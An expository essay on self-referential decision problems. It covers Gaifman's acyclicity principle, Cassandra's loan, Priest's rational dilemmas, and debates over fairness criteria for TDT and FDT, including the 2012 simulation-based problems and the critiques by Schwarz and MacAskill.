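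Another way to accept that the game can go ahead is to allow its description to be contradictory. Daynes, Pagas and colleagues (2015), in *Paraconsistent games and the limits of rational self-interest*, studied a game in which two players each instruct a banker either to give the other player $5 or to give them $1. They proved that a natural formal description of the game is inconsistent if it assumes that the players are rational and self-interested. They then analysed the game in a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement. The contradictions they could derive all involved what the players know, not who ends up with the money. They point out that people seem to have played this game, whereas nobody has ever met the barber who shaves exactly those men who don't shave themselves.

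In Adam's case, this approach would let the objector confine the contradiction to the description of a rational player, while Z. still pays a definite sum. But it doesn't determine which boxes Adam should take, which Gaifman's rule is meant to do.

### Reasons that refer to the choosing

Gaifman starts with a form an agent might use to explain a choice: "I make *A* true, for reasons *R*." Here *A* describes something the agent can bring about, such as Adam's having both boxes, and *R* is sufficient to justify choosing it. He models this on the logician's schema "'*A*' is true if *p*", where *p* gives the truth-conditions of *A*. The Liar sentence goes wrong because its truth-conditions lead back to its own truth. Gaifman argues that a justification goes wrong in the same way if the reasons for a choice lead back to the choosing.

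Gaifman's acyclicity principle allows a reason *R* for choosing *A* to refer to *A*, but not to the choosing of *A*, directly or indirectly. When there are several options, the reasons may mention any of them but may not refer essentially to the choosing among them. A reference is essential if one can't restate the reason without it.

Gaifman illustrates the difference between an option and choosing it with two more offers from Z. In the first, Z. will pay $100 if the agent makes *A* true, so the money is an ordinary reason for making *A* true. In the second, Z. will pay $100 if the agent *chooses* to make *A* true. A sensible agent then makes *A* true and tries to convince Z. that it was intentional, perhaps by making a visible effort. Even if Z. had a device that could read intentions, Gaifman thinks the agent couldn't try to have the intention for the sake of having it. An agent can bring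 about *A*, but can't make the reasons for doing so be of a certain kind.

Gaifman allows one exception, for choices that signal something to someone else. If I go to the airport to meet a friend who could easily get home alone, I may do so to let her know that I chose to come. My choosing is then part of my reason, but only as something I want her to know. Gaifman thinks the same is true of most tokens of friendship and of hostility.

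In the Irrational Man, Adam has a straightforward reason to take both boxes, which is that $20 is better than $10. His reason against it is that taking both for the straightforward reason would be rational, so he would lose a bonus he could have got by taking one. The principle excludes this second reason because it refers essentially to his choosing. Only the first reason is left, so Adam takes both boxes. On this account, the mistake comes at the first step, when Adam notices that taking both would be rational and starts looking for something else to do.

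The signalling exception matters if Z. keeps the bonus secret. Suppose Adam hears about the bonus from someone else and thinks Z. doesn't know he has. He may then take one box to make Z. think he is irrational, and collect $110. This works only if Z. can't tell what Adam is thinking, which is why the original Z. is a perfect reasoner.

Gaifman says he would accept the principle on grounds of coherence even if there were no paradoxes, and the intention-reading case gives it some independent support. It is less clear that this support extends to Adam. He only has to notice that, given what he now believes, taking the other option would pay more, and he can do that without producing a particular intention at will.

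### What follows for credences about one's own choice

An estimate of how likely I am to choose *A* is information about my choosing *A*. If I used it as a reason, my reasons would refer to my choosing. So the principle implies that agents should not rely on such estimates while they deliberate.

This connects the Irrational Man with two claims about self-prediction. Levi held that agents who are deliberating can't know what they will choose, since knowing it ends the deliberation. He also held that they can't rule out an option they still regard as feasible. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that agents should assign no probabilities to their own options. Gaifman presents both claims as consequences of acyclicity.

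He needs a weaker principle than Spohn does, though. He grants that credences about one's own choice are harmless as long as they don't affect the deliberation. EDT's formula uses the probability of a state given an act, not the probability of the act itself, so the act can have any positive probability. The principle restricts only how such credences are used, so it is compatible with Hájek's view that people can rationally have them.

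Credences about a choice can enter a calculation indirectly, however, through correlations. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem is 99% confident that the opaque box is full if she one-boxes, 1% confident that it is full if she two-boxes, and 30% confident that it is full overall. If *x* is her credence that she will one-box, then

0.3 = 0.99*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*)

and *x* is about 0.296. Her opinions about the box have committed her to an opinion about what she will do. Gaifman therefore requires that an agent's options be probabilistically independent of every event on which, in her judgment, the choice has no bearing. If *Y* is such an event and *X* is one of her options, then P(*Y* | *X*) must equal P(*Y*).

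### Cassandra and the loan

Gaifman also gives a more realistic example, without a bonus. Eve's friend Clive asks her for a short loan of $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Eve is inclined to agree. Then she meets Cassandra, who knows both of them and has an excellent record of predicting people's behaviour. Cassandra advises against the loan because Clive is unlikely to keep his promise. She also predicts that Eve, being a good soul, will lend him the money anyway, and Eve learns of this prediction.

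Eve averages her own credences with Cassandra's, giving Cassandra a weight that depends on her record. Not lending has a utility of 0. Gaifman supplies these figures for lending:

| If Eve lends | Utility | Eve's credence | Cassandra's credence | Cassandra weighted 0.8 | Cassandra weighted 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
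| The money is lost | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Expected utility of lending | | 8.9 | −3.3 | −0.86 | 0.36 |

Eve should refuse if Cassandra's weight is above about 0.73 and lend if it is below. The weight starts at 0.8, so Eve should refuse. But refusing would falsify Cassandra's second prediction and lower her weight to 0.7, in which case Eve should lend. Lending would confirm the prediction and raise the weight above 0.8, in which case Eve should refuse.

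The loop can also arise from a simpler rule than averaging credences. In another version, Eve follows anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time over five or more predictions, and follows her heart if there is no such expert. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses the loan, Cassandra's record falls to seven out of nine, or 78%, so she is no longer an expert and Eve should follow her heart, which favors lending. If Eve lends, the record rises to eight out of nine, or 89%, and she should have taken Cassandra's advice.

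Gaifman answers that Eve can't use Cassandra's advice to guide her choice and also use that choice as evidence of how good the advice is. The choice affects what Eve will know about Cassandra's record, but not how well Cassandra judges people. Eve should therefore leave the second prediction out of her deliberation, keep the weight at 0.8 and refuse the loan. He says she has no rational ground for regret.

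He also gives a companion case in which the expert, Jonah, gives Eve advice and adds that he knows she will take it. Taking the advice would then improve his record, which seems to give her a further reason to take it. As in the Rational Man, there is no contradiction, but Gaifman excludes the extra reason on the same grounds.

His treatment of Cassandra has an odd result if Clive asks again the next day. Eve's refusal is now in the past, and the principle lets agents refer freely to their past choices. Cassandra's weight is therefore 0.7 and lending has an expected utility of 0.36, so Eve should agree. She refuses on Monday and lends on Tuesday, having learned only that she refused, and she could have foreseen all this on Monday. This makes it harder to believe that Eve had no rational ground for regret, though it is not a contradiction.

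### Does the principle rule out too much?

People often seem to predict their own choices while making them. Someone with a job offer might think it 70% likely that she will accept. Gaifman describes her as having delegated the decision to a partner who acts on feeling and whose habits she has observed for some time. Similarly, he holds that when someone chooses impulsively, the real choice was to go with the impulse, and the rest is implementation. Someone who decides to toss a coin has likewise already chosen, and can then assign probabilities to the result.

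He also allows some forecasts. Suppose I know my preferences but am slow at arithmetic, and a quicker friend who also knows them tells me that I will choose *A*. I may choose *A* without finishing the sum, because I had already decided to take whichever option the calculation favoured and my friend has only done the calculation for me.

Each of these descriptions is plausible, but together they make the principle hard to test. Gaifman admits that the line between deliberation and intuition is often "hopelessly blurred", and suggests that a theorist may draw it arbitrarily for the sake of a coherent account. He similarly treats choices people make to impress themselves as signals to a later self or as signs of a divided agent. In Godard's *Breathless*, for example, a woman turns her lover over to the police to convince herself that she doesn't love him. If a theorist can always redescribe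 an apparent counterexample as delegation or signalling, the principle is more a recommendation about how to model choices than a discovery about them.

The principle is also more permissive than the word "inert" suggests, because it lets agents refer to their future choices as well as their past ones. Suppose that, before he chooses, Adam can buy a $5 pill that will make him do the opposite of whatever he judges best. He can expect to net at least $105, and taking the pill for that reason isn't circular. So Z.'s promise can be an excellent reason for doing something, but Adam can't use it in making the choice it refers to.

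### Newcomb's problem again

The independence requirement seems to favour two-boxing. The contents of the opaque box were fixed before the choice, and if the choice has no bearing on them, their probabilities must be the same whichever option the agent takes. Even EDT's formula then favours taking both boxes, by $1,000.

Gaifman nevertheless recommends one-boxing, so agency wins what he calls the "tug of war between causality and agency". Following Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, he replaces the predictor with a long series of trials. Eve plays and watches others play, and she nearly always sees one-boxers find the money and two-boxers find an empty box. After enough trials, he thinks, she can no longer honestly judge that her choice has no bearing on what she will find. The requirement then doesn't apply, and she may use the correlation.

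In his 1979 paper, Lewis argued that two sufficiently similar prisoners face a Newcomb problem, because each needs to predict the other with an average reliability only slightly above 0.5. Gaifman objects that similarity doesn't imply dependence. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms land heads equally often, but the result of one toss is no guide to the other, so the average reliability is exactly 0.5. It would take very strong evidence to show that it was even 0.5005.

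Gaifman also rejects Lewis's reply that two-boxers are poor because someone has arranged things against them. He argues that intelligent people can do nothing about it if nature puts them at a disadvantage, but a two-boxer can start taking one box. He predicts that he would soon switch in a world with repeated Newcomb games, and suspects that Lewis would too. Gaifman says that if Lewis didn't, he would be a martyr to a metaphysical theory of counterfactuals.

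The principle probably does little to settle whether to take one box or both. A two-boxer can accept it, judge that the choice has no bearing on a box somebody has already filled, and take both. The disagreement is about when a choice has a bearing on an event, and Gaifman leaves this to the agent's judgment. The gene story makes the difficulty worse, because a long series of observations might show that smokers nearly always have the gene and abstainers nearly always lack it. If accumulated evidence is enough to make the contents of a box depend on a choice, one would need some further reason to deny that the gene depends on the choice to smoke.

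### Are these offers real dilemmas?

Gaifman assumes that a rational agent always has an acceptable option, and looks for the bad reason that made it seem otherwise. Graham Priest instead defended the view that rationality sometimes makes demands that nobody can meet, in *Rational Dilemmas* (2002). Christensen's *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas* (2021) cites that article for a dilemma based on Newcomb's problem.

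Priest (2006), in *Rejection: Denial and Dilemmas*, argues from the principle that if you know one option will bring you more money than the other, you ought to take it. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds $10, the second box holds $100 or nothing, and the predictor is infallible. If the second box holds *c*, taking both brings *c* + $10 and taking the second box alone brings *c*, so you ought to take both. But if you take the second box alone you will get $100, and if you take both you will get $10, so you ought to take the second box alone. Since the same principle supports both conclusions, Priest thinks we should accept both, which means that whatever you do, you will fail to do something rationality requires.

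One might object that if you take only the second box and get $100, you would not have got $110 by taking both. The predictor would have foreseen that choice and left the second box empty, so you would have got $10. Priest replies that this objection concerns what *would* have happened, whereas his principle concerns what *will* happen if you choose an option. He says we often deliberate well with plain "if" statements of that kind, as when we reason that we will miss the bus if we don't leave now, so we leave and catch it.

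He also gives an example without money: "It is irrational to believe this statement". Anyone who believes it holds a belief that they also believe is irrational to hold, and that is irrational. So one ought not to believe it. But this argument establishes that the statement is true, and one ought to believe what one has conclusive grounds for. This example is closer to Z.'s offer than Newcomb's problem is, because the statement is itself about irrationality.

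If Priest's view is extended to Adam, he ought to take one box and also ought to take both, which would explain why he expects to regret either choice. But Z. still has to decide whether to pay. If violating any requirement makes a choice irrational, Adam will earn the bonus whatever he does. He would then get $110 for taking one box and $120 for taking both, so he ought to take both, and it is no longer clear what requirement he would violate by doing so. Like tossing a coin, calling the situation a dilemma doesn't stop the loop. A defender of dilemmas would have to say that Adam is somehow still required to take one box even though taking both pays more.

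Christensen's examples are about belief and don't involve self-reference, but his definition of a dilemma is useful here. He says someone faces a dilemma if every available response violates some rational principle, even if one response is clearly the least bad. On this definition, one could agree with Gaifman that Adam should take the $20 and still think Adam violates a rational principle by ignoring an inference he is able to make.

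### When the offer names a theory

Z.'s bonus depends on Adam's own rationality, whereas the box described earlier holds $2,000 only when a rule, CDT, recommends leaving it. As before, leaving the box alone pays $1,000.

The principle has no effect on someone who doesn't follow CDT. She can work out what CDT recommends, infer what is in the box, and choose accordingly. Her reasons refer to the result of a calculation, not to her own choosing.

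The case of someone who knows that she follows CDT is less clear. She could point out that her reasons are also about a calculation, and that Gaifman lets people use a quick friend's arithmetic. But Z. could likewise avoid the word "irrational" by offering his bonus for failing to maximise expected utility. If that were enough to avoid the principle, Adam would face the same loop again. Gaifman says that indirect and disguised references to the choosing count, and a reference to a calculation that the agent knows will determine her choice seems to be one.

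If the principle does apply, however, it helps her much less than it helped Adam. He could still compare $20 with $10 after setting the bonus aside, whereas setting aside the sentence about CDT leaves her comparing $1,000 with a closed box about which she knows nothing. She should take the box if her credence that it is full is above one half, but the principle gives her no way to set that credence.

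She also has to ignore more than Adam does. His bonus doesn't exist until he has earned it, whereas somebody has already filled her box or left it empty. If the ban somehow leads CDT to recommend leaving the box, then the box holds $2,000. A bystander can work this out from the rule and take the money, while she has to settle for $1,000 because in her case the same reasoning would refer to her own choice. Skalse's 2021 box has this feature too.

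## Boxes filled by simulating a decision theory, and the search for fair problems, 2010–2019

Lewis and Gaifman asked whether anyone could keep a promise to pay for irrational choices. Such puzzles began to matter for another reason around 2010, when Eliezer Yudkowsky was defending TDT largely on the grounds that its followers end up richer than followers of CDT or EDT. But a hostile enough environment can make the followers of any theory poor, so he needed to explain which problems count in that comparison.

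Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, called a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. CDT is reflectively inconsistent for an agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem next week. If she could rewrite her algorithm to one-box in that problem and otherwise stay the same, CDT would recommend doing so, because the rewrite would cause the predictor to leave her the million.

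Whether an agent would wish for a different algorithm can't be a test of rationality by itself, as Yudkowsky showed with a case he called the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence offers a parent box A, which holds $1,000, or box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she picks a box because it comes first alphabetically. Taking A to save the child doesn't help, because the superintelligence can read her thoughts and would see that she was calculating consequences. A parent who could edit her own code would add a rule to choose alphabetically for an hour that day. Yudkowsky didn't think her wish for a different algorithm counted against maximising expected utility, because the superintelligence was prejudiced in favour of agents who choose alphabetically.

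He therefore called a problem "fair" if doing worse in it than other agents shows a lack of rationality. This definition explains the purpose of fair problems but gives no way to tell which problems are fair.

### Payoffs that depend only on the decision

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a problem is *decision-determined* if its description of how the agent gets her payoff mentions no property of hers except her decision-type, meaning the sort of choice she makes at some point in the problem. The description of Newcomb's problem mentions her decision-type twice, when the predictor fills the opaque box and when she takes her boxes. It doesn't mention her genes, her age or her way of thinking, so agents who choose alike have the same prospects, even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes.

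The requirement applies to a problem's description, not to the outcomes agents have had so far. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month, but only because they all happened to have a gene that makes B work badly. Agents who made the same choice have done equally well, but the outcome still depends on the gene.

Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem fails the test because, in a footnote, he has the predictor leave the box empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky dropped that detail. Discriminating problems also fail, because their descriptions mention the agent's theory.

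CDT does best on a narrower class of *action-determined* problems, whose descriptions mention only what the agent has actually done. A causal decision theorist might say that only these are fair, since a predictor who responds to what people are going to do is as arbitrary as one who responds to whether they think the sky is green. Yudkowsky replied with Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. In Yudkowsky's version, rescuing him would cost a selfish driver $20 in food and petrol, and she will do it only if she expects him to pay her $100 afterwards. If the hitchhiker will see no reason to pay once he is home, and his face shows this, the driver leaves him there. She only wants the $100 and has no interest in rewarding irrationality. People often treat each other according to what they expect of each other, so Yudkowsky thought a decision theory should be able to handle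 such situations.

Yudkowsky described an agent called Gloria to show what can be achieved on the wider class of decision-determined problems. Gloria knows the expected payoff for each decision-type and chooses the one with the highest. Nobody can do better than her in these problems, because the payoff for each decision-type is the same for everyone. Yudkowsky intended TDT to choose as Gloria does in any decision-determined problem that the agent fully understands. If it does, there is a natural class of problems in which TDT is never outperformed.

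### Two problems from 2012

In 2012, a pseudonymous critic posted two problems online in which TDT loses, even though the payoffs seem to depend only on which boxes the agent takes. The critic contrasted them with an openly discriminatory problem, in which the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the agent runs TDT and otherwise puts the million in it.

In the critic's first problem, one box holds $1,000 as usual. Before the agent arrived, the predictor simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. It put $1,000,000 in the second box if the simulated agent one-boxed, and nothing otherwise. The predictor tells the agent all this except what the simulated agent chose.

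A follower of TDT reasons that the same procedure produces both her own choice and the simulated one. She gets $1,000 if it two-boxes and $1,000,000 if it one-boxes, so she one-boxes. Anyone else can follow this reasoning, conclude that the second box is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. A follower of CDT can take both without working this out, because doing so is $1,000 better whatever the second box holds. A follower of EDT has to work out what the simulated agent did, but once he knows, his own choice is no further evidence about the box, so he takes both too.

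The difference can be much larger than $1,000, because TDT recommends one-boxing as long as the first box holds less than $1,000,000. If that box holds $999,999, a follower of TDT leaves with $1,000,000, while everyone else can leave with $1,999,999.

The second problem has ten numbered boxes, one of which holds $1,000,000, and the agent may take only one box. The predictor used simulations to determine how likely a TDT agent is to take each box, then put the money in the least likely one, or the lowest-numbered of these if several tied.

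The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 0.1. The money is in a box with the smallest probability, so a TDT agent's chance of winning is also at most 0.1. She does best by taking each box with probability 0.1. All ten boxes are then tied, so the money is in box 1, and anyone else who can follow the argument takes box 1 and wins for certain. With *n* boxes, a TDT agent's best chance is 1/*n*, and anyone else who can follow the argument still wins for certain.

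This result depends heavily on how the predictor breaks ties. If it broke them at random, nobody could work out where the money was, and everyone would have a 10% chance. The predictor also has to know the exact probabilities. If it only ran the simulation many times and counted, the counts would rarely tie, the money would be in a more or less random box, and outsiders who couldn't see the counts would have almost no advantage.

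### Are the two problems decision-determined?

In both problems, the predictor fills the boxes without examining the chooser, so the contents are the same for everyone, including a follower of TDT. Neither description mentions any property of the chooser except which boxes she takes. Both problems are therefore decision-determined if Yudkowsky's definition is taken literally. They even count as action-determined, which is why CDT does so well.

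But a follower of TDT regards the simulated choice as an instance of her own decision-type. If she is right, the payoffs for each decision-type are not the same for everyone:

| Who is choosing | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| A follower of TDT, as she sees it | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Anyone else | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The argument that nobody can beat Gloria assumed that these payoffs were the same for every agent. It therefore covers this problem only if the simulated choice counts as a fixed fact about the box, rather than as the decision-type of a TDT agent in the room. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't specify which it is.

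The difference matters a great deal if the predictor simulates Gloria herself. If she treats the simulated choice as a fixed fact, two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever that choice was, so she two-boxes. The simulated Gloria did the same, so the second box is empty and she gets $1,000. Nobody else can do better, because the box is empty for them too. If she instead treats the simulated choice as her own, she one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, but other people can get $1,001,000 by two-boxing. "TDT wins" could therefore mean that nobody does better than Gloria or that she gets $1,000,000, and she can't achieve both.

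In the ten-box problem, the argument fails at an earlier step, because it assumes that Gloria knows what each choice pays. The money is in the box she is least likely to take. If she knew which box that was, she would take it, so it would not be the box she was least likely to take. This diagonal construction makes it impossible for her to know what each choice pays.

Many readers thought the problems were unfair anyway. One imagined someone who fills two boxes based on a guess about what Alice will take, offers the same boxes to Alice and Bob, and is then surprised that Bob does better. Another was reminded of the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which anyone except Lucas can consistently assert.

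A follower of TDT probably could not escape the problem by changing an irrelevant detail of her algorithm so that the predictor no longer recognises it as TDT. Whether the predictor recognises it doesn't matter, because TDT takes account of any calculation logically linked to the agent's own, and an irrelevant change leaves that link in place. If the altered algorithm yields two-boxing, TDT yields it too, for the same reasons, and the box is empty.

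A more promising suggestion for the ten-box problem is to give each TDT agent a random label in advance. Agents labelled A always take box 1, and agents labelled B always take box 2. If the predictor simulated an A-agent, the other nine boxes are tied at zero, so the money is in box 2 and a B-agent gets it. If the predictor simulated a B-agent, the money is in box 1 and an A-agent gets it. A TDT agent therefore wins half the time, and an outsider who doesn't know which kind was simulated can't do better. But if the predictor publishes the simulated agent's code, outsiders again always win. And if the predictor averages over both kinds of agent, the money is in box 3, which neither kind takes.

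The critic also asked whether a TDT agent who expected such problems would want to switch to CDT. One reader answered that she wouldn't, because the simulated agent would also switch and then two-box, leaving only $1,000. This assumes that the simulated agent can switch too. If the predictor instead simulates an unmodified TDT agent who is already in the room, anyone who switched to CDT beforehand gets $1,001,000. TDT is then reflectively inconsistent, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about CDT.

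### Does the simulation contain itself?

Some readers doubted that the predictor could have done what it claims. It tells the agent that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem, so it must have told the simulated agent the same thing. If the predictor never lies, it must then have run an earlier simulation, and so on without end.

One remedy is for the predictor to say that either it has run such a simulation or the listener is in it. A follower of CDT knows she isn't the simulated agent, whereas a follower of TDT can't be sure. Another remedy is to announce only a rule, such as "The second box is full if and only if TDT yields one-boxing in response to this announcement." This announcement can be true both inside and outside the simulation.

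A more general worry was that the description might have no solution. TDT had no complete formal definition, and one reader pointed out that logicians can't just assume that a formal system can refer to itself. Gödel had to construct his self-referential sentences explicitly. Another reader replied that one can do the same here. Given a program for the agent, it is possible to write a program for the predictor and the room. It would work roughly as follows:

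1. Write an announcement that describes the boxes and the rule for filling them, and identifies the TDT program.
2. Run the TDT program on that announcement and record its choice.
3. Fill the boxes according to the rule.
4. Give the same announcement to whoever enters the room, and pay them according to what they take.

Nobody tells the TDT program its own output in advance, so no step requires an earlier simulation, and the whole procedure finishes if the TDT program does. Finishing is not guaranteed. If an agent running the named program tried to find out what was in the box by running it again, each copy would start another and she would never reach a choice. TDT is supposed to avoid this regress by comparing what would follow from each possible output without first computing the actual one. One reader thought that CDT would not avoid it in a ten-box problem built around CDT. If the simulated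 program does finish, the description is consistent and fixes every payoff, so the only remaining dispute is about fairness.

The reply also shows why the announcement has to be identical in both runs. If a follower of TDT could tell she was the real agent, she could work out what the simulated agent had done given its different information, and then take both boxes for $1,001,000 like everyone else.

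### A version for every theory

The critic's first problem works only against theories that recommend one-boxing when the predictor simulates one of their own followers. If the predictor simulates a follower of CDT, the simulated agent two-boxes, so the second box is empty and nobody can get more than $1,000.

The ten-box problem is much more general. For any theory XDT, the predictor can put the prize in the box that a follower of XDT is least likely to take. Followers of XDT then have at most a 10% chance of getting the prize, while a follower of some other theory, given enough computing power, can calculate what XDT recommends and take the right box. One reader inferred that there may be no best decision theory, and Skalse later argued for the same conclusion with a simpler box. Another reader thought the inference was premature, because one could look for a definition of fairness that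 excludes such problems.

Sorensen's demon, by contrast, predicts the choice of whoever is playing and puts the money in the box it expects them not to take. Without the added bonus, anyone whose choice the demon can foresee gets nothing, whatever theory they follow, while anyone who can toss a coin that the demon can't foresee gets the money half the time, so the problem is equally hard for everyone. In the ten-box problem, everyone except the followers of one theory faces a prediction of somebody else's choice.

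The critic tried to answer the charge of bias by leaving TDT's name out of the first problem. In one version, the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a follower of TDT or a follower of CDT. The second box is full half the time, because the simulated TDT agent one-boxes and the simulated CDT agent doesn't. A real TDT agent one-boxes and expects 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000. A real CDT agent takes both boxes and expects $501,000. The predictor treats the two theories alike, but the CDT agent still does better by $1,000. TDT agents could catch up only if TDT recommended two-boxing, but then the second box would always be empty and everyone would get $1,000.

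### The criterion in the FDT paper

By 2017, FDT had largely replaced TDT. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* attributes this to cases such as "counterfactual mugging", in which a predictor tosses a coin and asks for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000 to anyone it expects would have paid on tails. TDT recommends refusing to pay the $100.

FDT's defenders still needed to define a class of fair problems. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that FDT appears to be superior to CDT and EDT whenever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". The condition about beliefs rules out cases like those Lewis discussed, in which the predictor's true policy isn't the one it advertised. The condition about behaviour rules out discriminating problems and problems in which a mind reader pays people for what they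 would do in a different problem.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that they could not yet make this precise, and gave an example much like the ten-box problem. In the example, Fiona follows FDT, Carl follows CDT and Eve follows EDT. Someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl and Eve might win. Yudkowsky and Soares thought this was intuitively unfair, and that one should compare Fiona's result with Carl's result when the game uses a copy of Carl. But they didn't know how to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent one that is unfair to another, or whether an equivalent always exists.

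The problems of 2012 are fairly easy to convert. In the first, an agent who follows FDT gets $1,000,000 when the predictor simulates FDT, and an agent who follows CDT gets $1,000 when it simulates CDT, so FDT does far better. In the ten-box problem, a follower of either theory has at most a 10% chance of winning against her own simulation. But if each agent faces a simulation of her own theory, the predictor is in effect simulating whoever is choosing. The first problem then becomes a version of Newcomb's problem, and the ten-box problem becomes a version of the box that punishes whoever is choosing. Two-boxers never accepted Newcomb's problem as a good way to compare theories, so the conversion won't persuade them.

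### Measuring success

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) published parts of his report on the FDT paper for a philosophy journal. He argued that its criterion of fairness depends on the meaning of "depends". If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it refers to what would happen if she acted differently, a causal decision theorist will reply that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends partly on the contents of a box, which she can't affect. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in many, though not all, fair problems, but he called it "a very special and peculiar reading, tailored to FDT".

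Schwarz also doubted that FDT's followers do better in any straightforward sense. Suppose a blackmailer who predicts people very well, but not perfectly, threatens to ruin someone unless they pay $1. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. But among people who have already been threatened, those who follow CDT pay $1 and end up much better off than those who follow FDT. FDT may do better if we count how often each group is threatened. Schwarz agreed that an engineer designing an agent should consider how often it would be threatened, but the engineer would also have to consider whether anyone was out to punish followers of FDT.

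Schwarz's own counterexample resembles the first problem of 2012. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He thinks that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. If FDT had recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends that he have them. But his father, like the simulated agent, has already chosen, and the son already exists. A follower of CDT with the same father would not have children and would avoid the misery. One reader objected that if every generation of the family chose as the others did, the story could never have started. Schwarz replied that he meant the link between father and son to be imperfect, which removes the contradiction.

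MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) makes several similar objections. One is that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between assessing acts, agents and decision procedures. CDT and EDT are usually accounts of which acts are rational. If FDT is an account of which procedure it would be best to have, then it isn't really their rival. A causal decision theorist can say that two-boxing is the rational act and also that it would be better to be the sort of person who one-boxes.

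MacAskill also argued that the best decision procedure depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his child to follow anything but FDT. In the real world, he would not want her to follow CDT, EDT or FDT all the time, because nobody can do the calculations and people need simpler rules. Defenders of FDT would exclude the stake example as an unfair problem, but MacAskill thought it was "a pretty weak argument" to appeal to fair problems without being able to define them or explain why they matter. He added that even the standard examples beg the question, because each theory has its own account of expected utility and does best by that account.

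In MacAskill's main example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has left a note explaining that she put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right. FDT recommends taking Left. The problem seems to meet the FDT paper's criterion for fairness, since the agent's beliefs are accurate and the predictor responds only to the predicted choice. But even if everyone agreed on which problems were fair, they could still disagree about how to score the results. Among everyone who faces this predictor, those disposed to take Left nearly always find no bomb and pay nothing, while those disposed to take Right nearly always pay $100. Among only those who see a bomb in Left, however, the people who take Right do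 much better.

Abram Demski, who also works on decision theory, replied to MacAskill that nobody should state a decision problem without a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he called the problem's "construction". One then scores agents on the whole construction, including the cases with no bomb. This reasonable demand would exclude some problems that no agent of a certain kind could face, but not the problems of 2012, because their construction is simple. One runs a program, fills some boxes and invites people in, and whether a box is full doesn't depend on who they are.

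In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) argued that decision theories should be judged by their results. He compared a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, except that the experiments are imaginary and the details of the case determine the results. On this view, people who disagree about Newcomb's problem mainly disagree about what the experiment should vary. Two-boxing does better if we vary the act and keep the contents of the boxes fixed, and one-boxing does better if we vary the agent's theory and let the predictor respond.

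The first problem of 2012 complicates this, because there are three things one could vary:

| What the experiment varies | Which does better | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| The act, with the second box full | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| The theory the agent follows | CDT rather than TDT | $1,000 |
| What TDT recommends, for an agent who follows it | One-boxing | $999,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the agent, so changing her theory has the same effect as changing what her theory recommends. Here the two changes have opposite effects. Someone choosing which theory to adopt would look at the second row and prefer CDT, whereas someone deciding what TDT should recommend would look at the third and prefer one-boxing. Greene holds that a theory's success has to generalise beyond particular cases, and criticises EDT because its followers do well in Newcomb's problem but badly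 when both boxes are transparent. But no theory's success can generalise to a ten-box problem built around that theory, so a success-first theorist also needs a way to limit which problems count.

*Decision Theory is multifaceted* notes a further difficulty, which is that the best choice can depend on when a problem begins. In counterfactual mugging, paying is the best policy if the problem starts before the coin toss, but refusing is better if it starts after the agent has seen the coin land tails. One might start the evaluation when she makes up her mind, when she first became conscious, or even at the beginning of the universe. Until the starting point is settled, it is unclear what counts as her behaviour in the dilemma. The same question arises for a simulation run before the agent enters the room. If the problem includes the simulation, a follower of TDT in effect acts twice and everyone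 else acts once, whereas if it begins when the agent enters the room, everyone faces the same two boxes.

### Which problems will agents face?

In 2012, the critic ended by asking whether agents are more likely to meet problems like Newcomb's, in which TDT does well, or problems like the two new ones. Someone replied that this was a better question than whether the new problems were fair. They argued that we don't yet know which problems we or the agents we build will face, but may know more later, so it would be a mistake to fix a formal decision theory permanently now. They concluded that agents should remain able to reason about decision theory as people do.

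Yudkowsky had used a similar argument against causal decision theorists. He wrote that one may call an invented dilemma unfair, but that it is useless to object that real life is unfair. If even a slight blush affects whether a driver rescues someone, then CDT miscalculates the value of being trustworthy, even if Newcomb's predictor is artificial. By the same reasoning, if people often set traps for followers of FDT, objecting that the traps were unfair would be of little use.

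The argument doesn't clearly favour any theory. Schwarz thinks that problems like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma are common in real life but that Newcomb's problem practically never arises. He would therefore build an agent that follows CDT and cares about other people. Such an agent would cooperate with its twin because it doesn't want the twin to go to prison, and if it were also vengeful, it would be a poor target for blackmail. If he is right about how often these problems arise, changing what an agent wants could provide much of FDT's practical advantage without changing how the agent decides.

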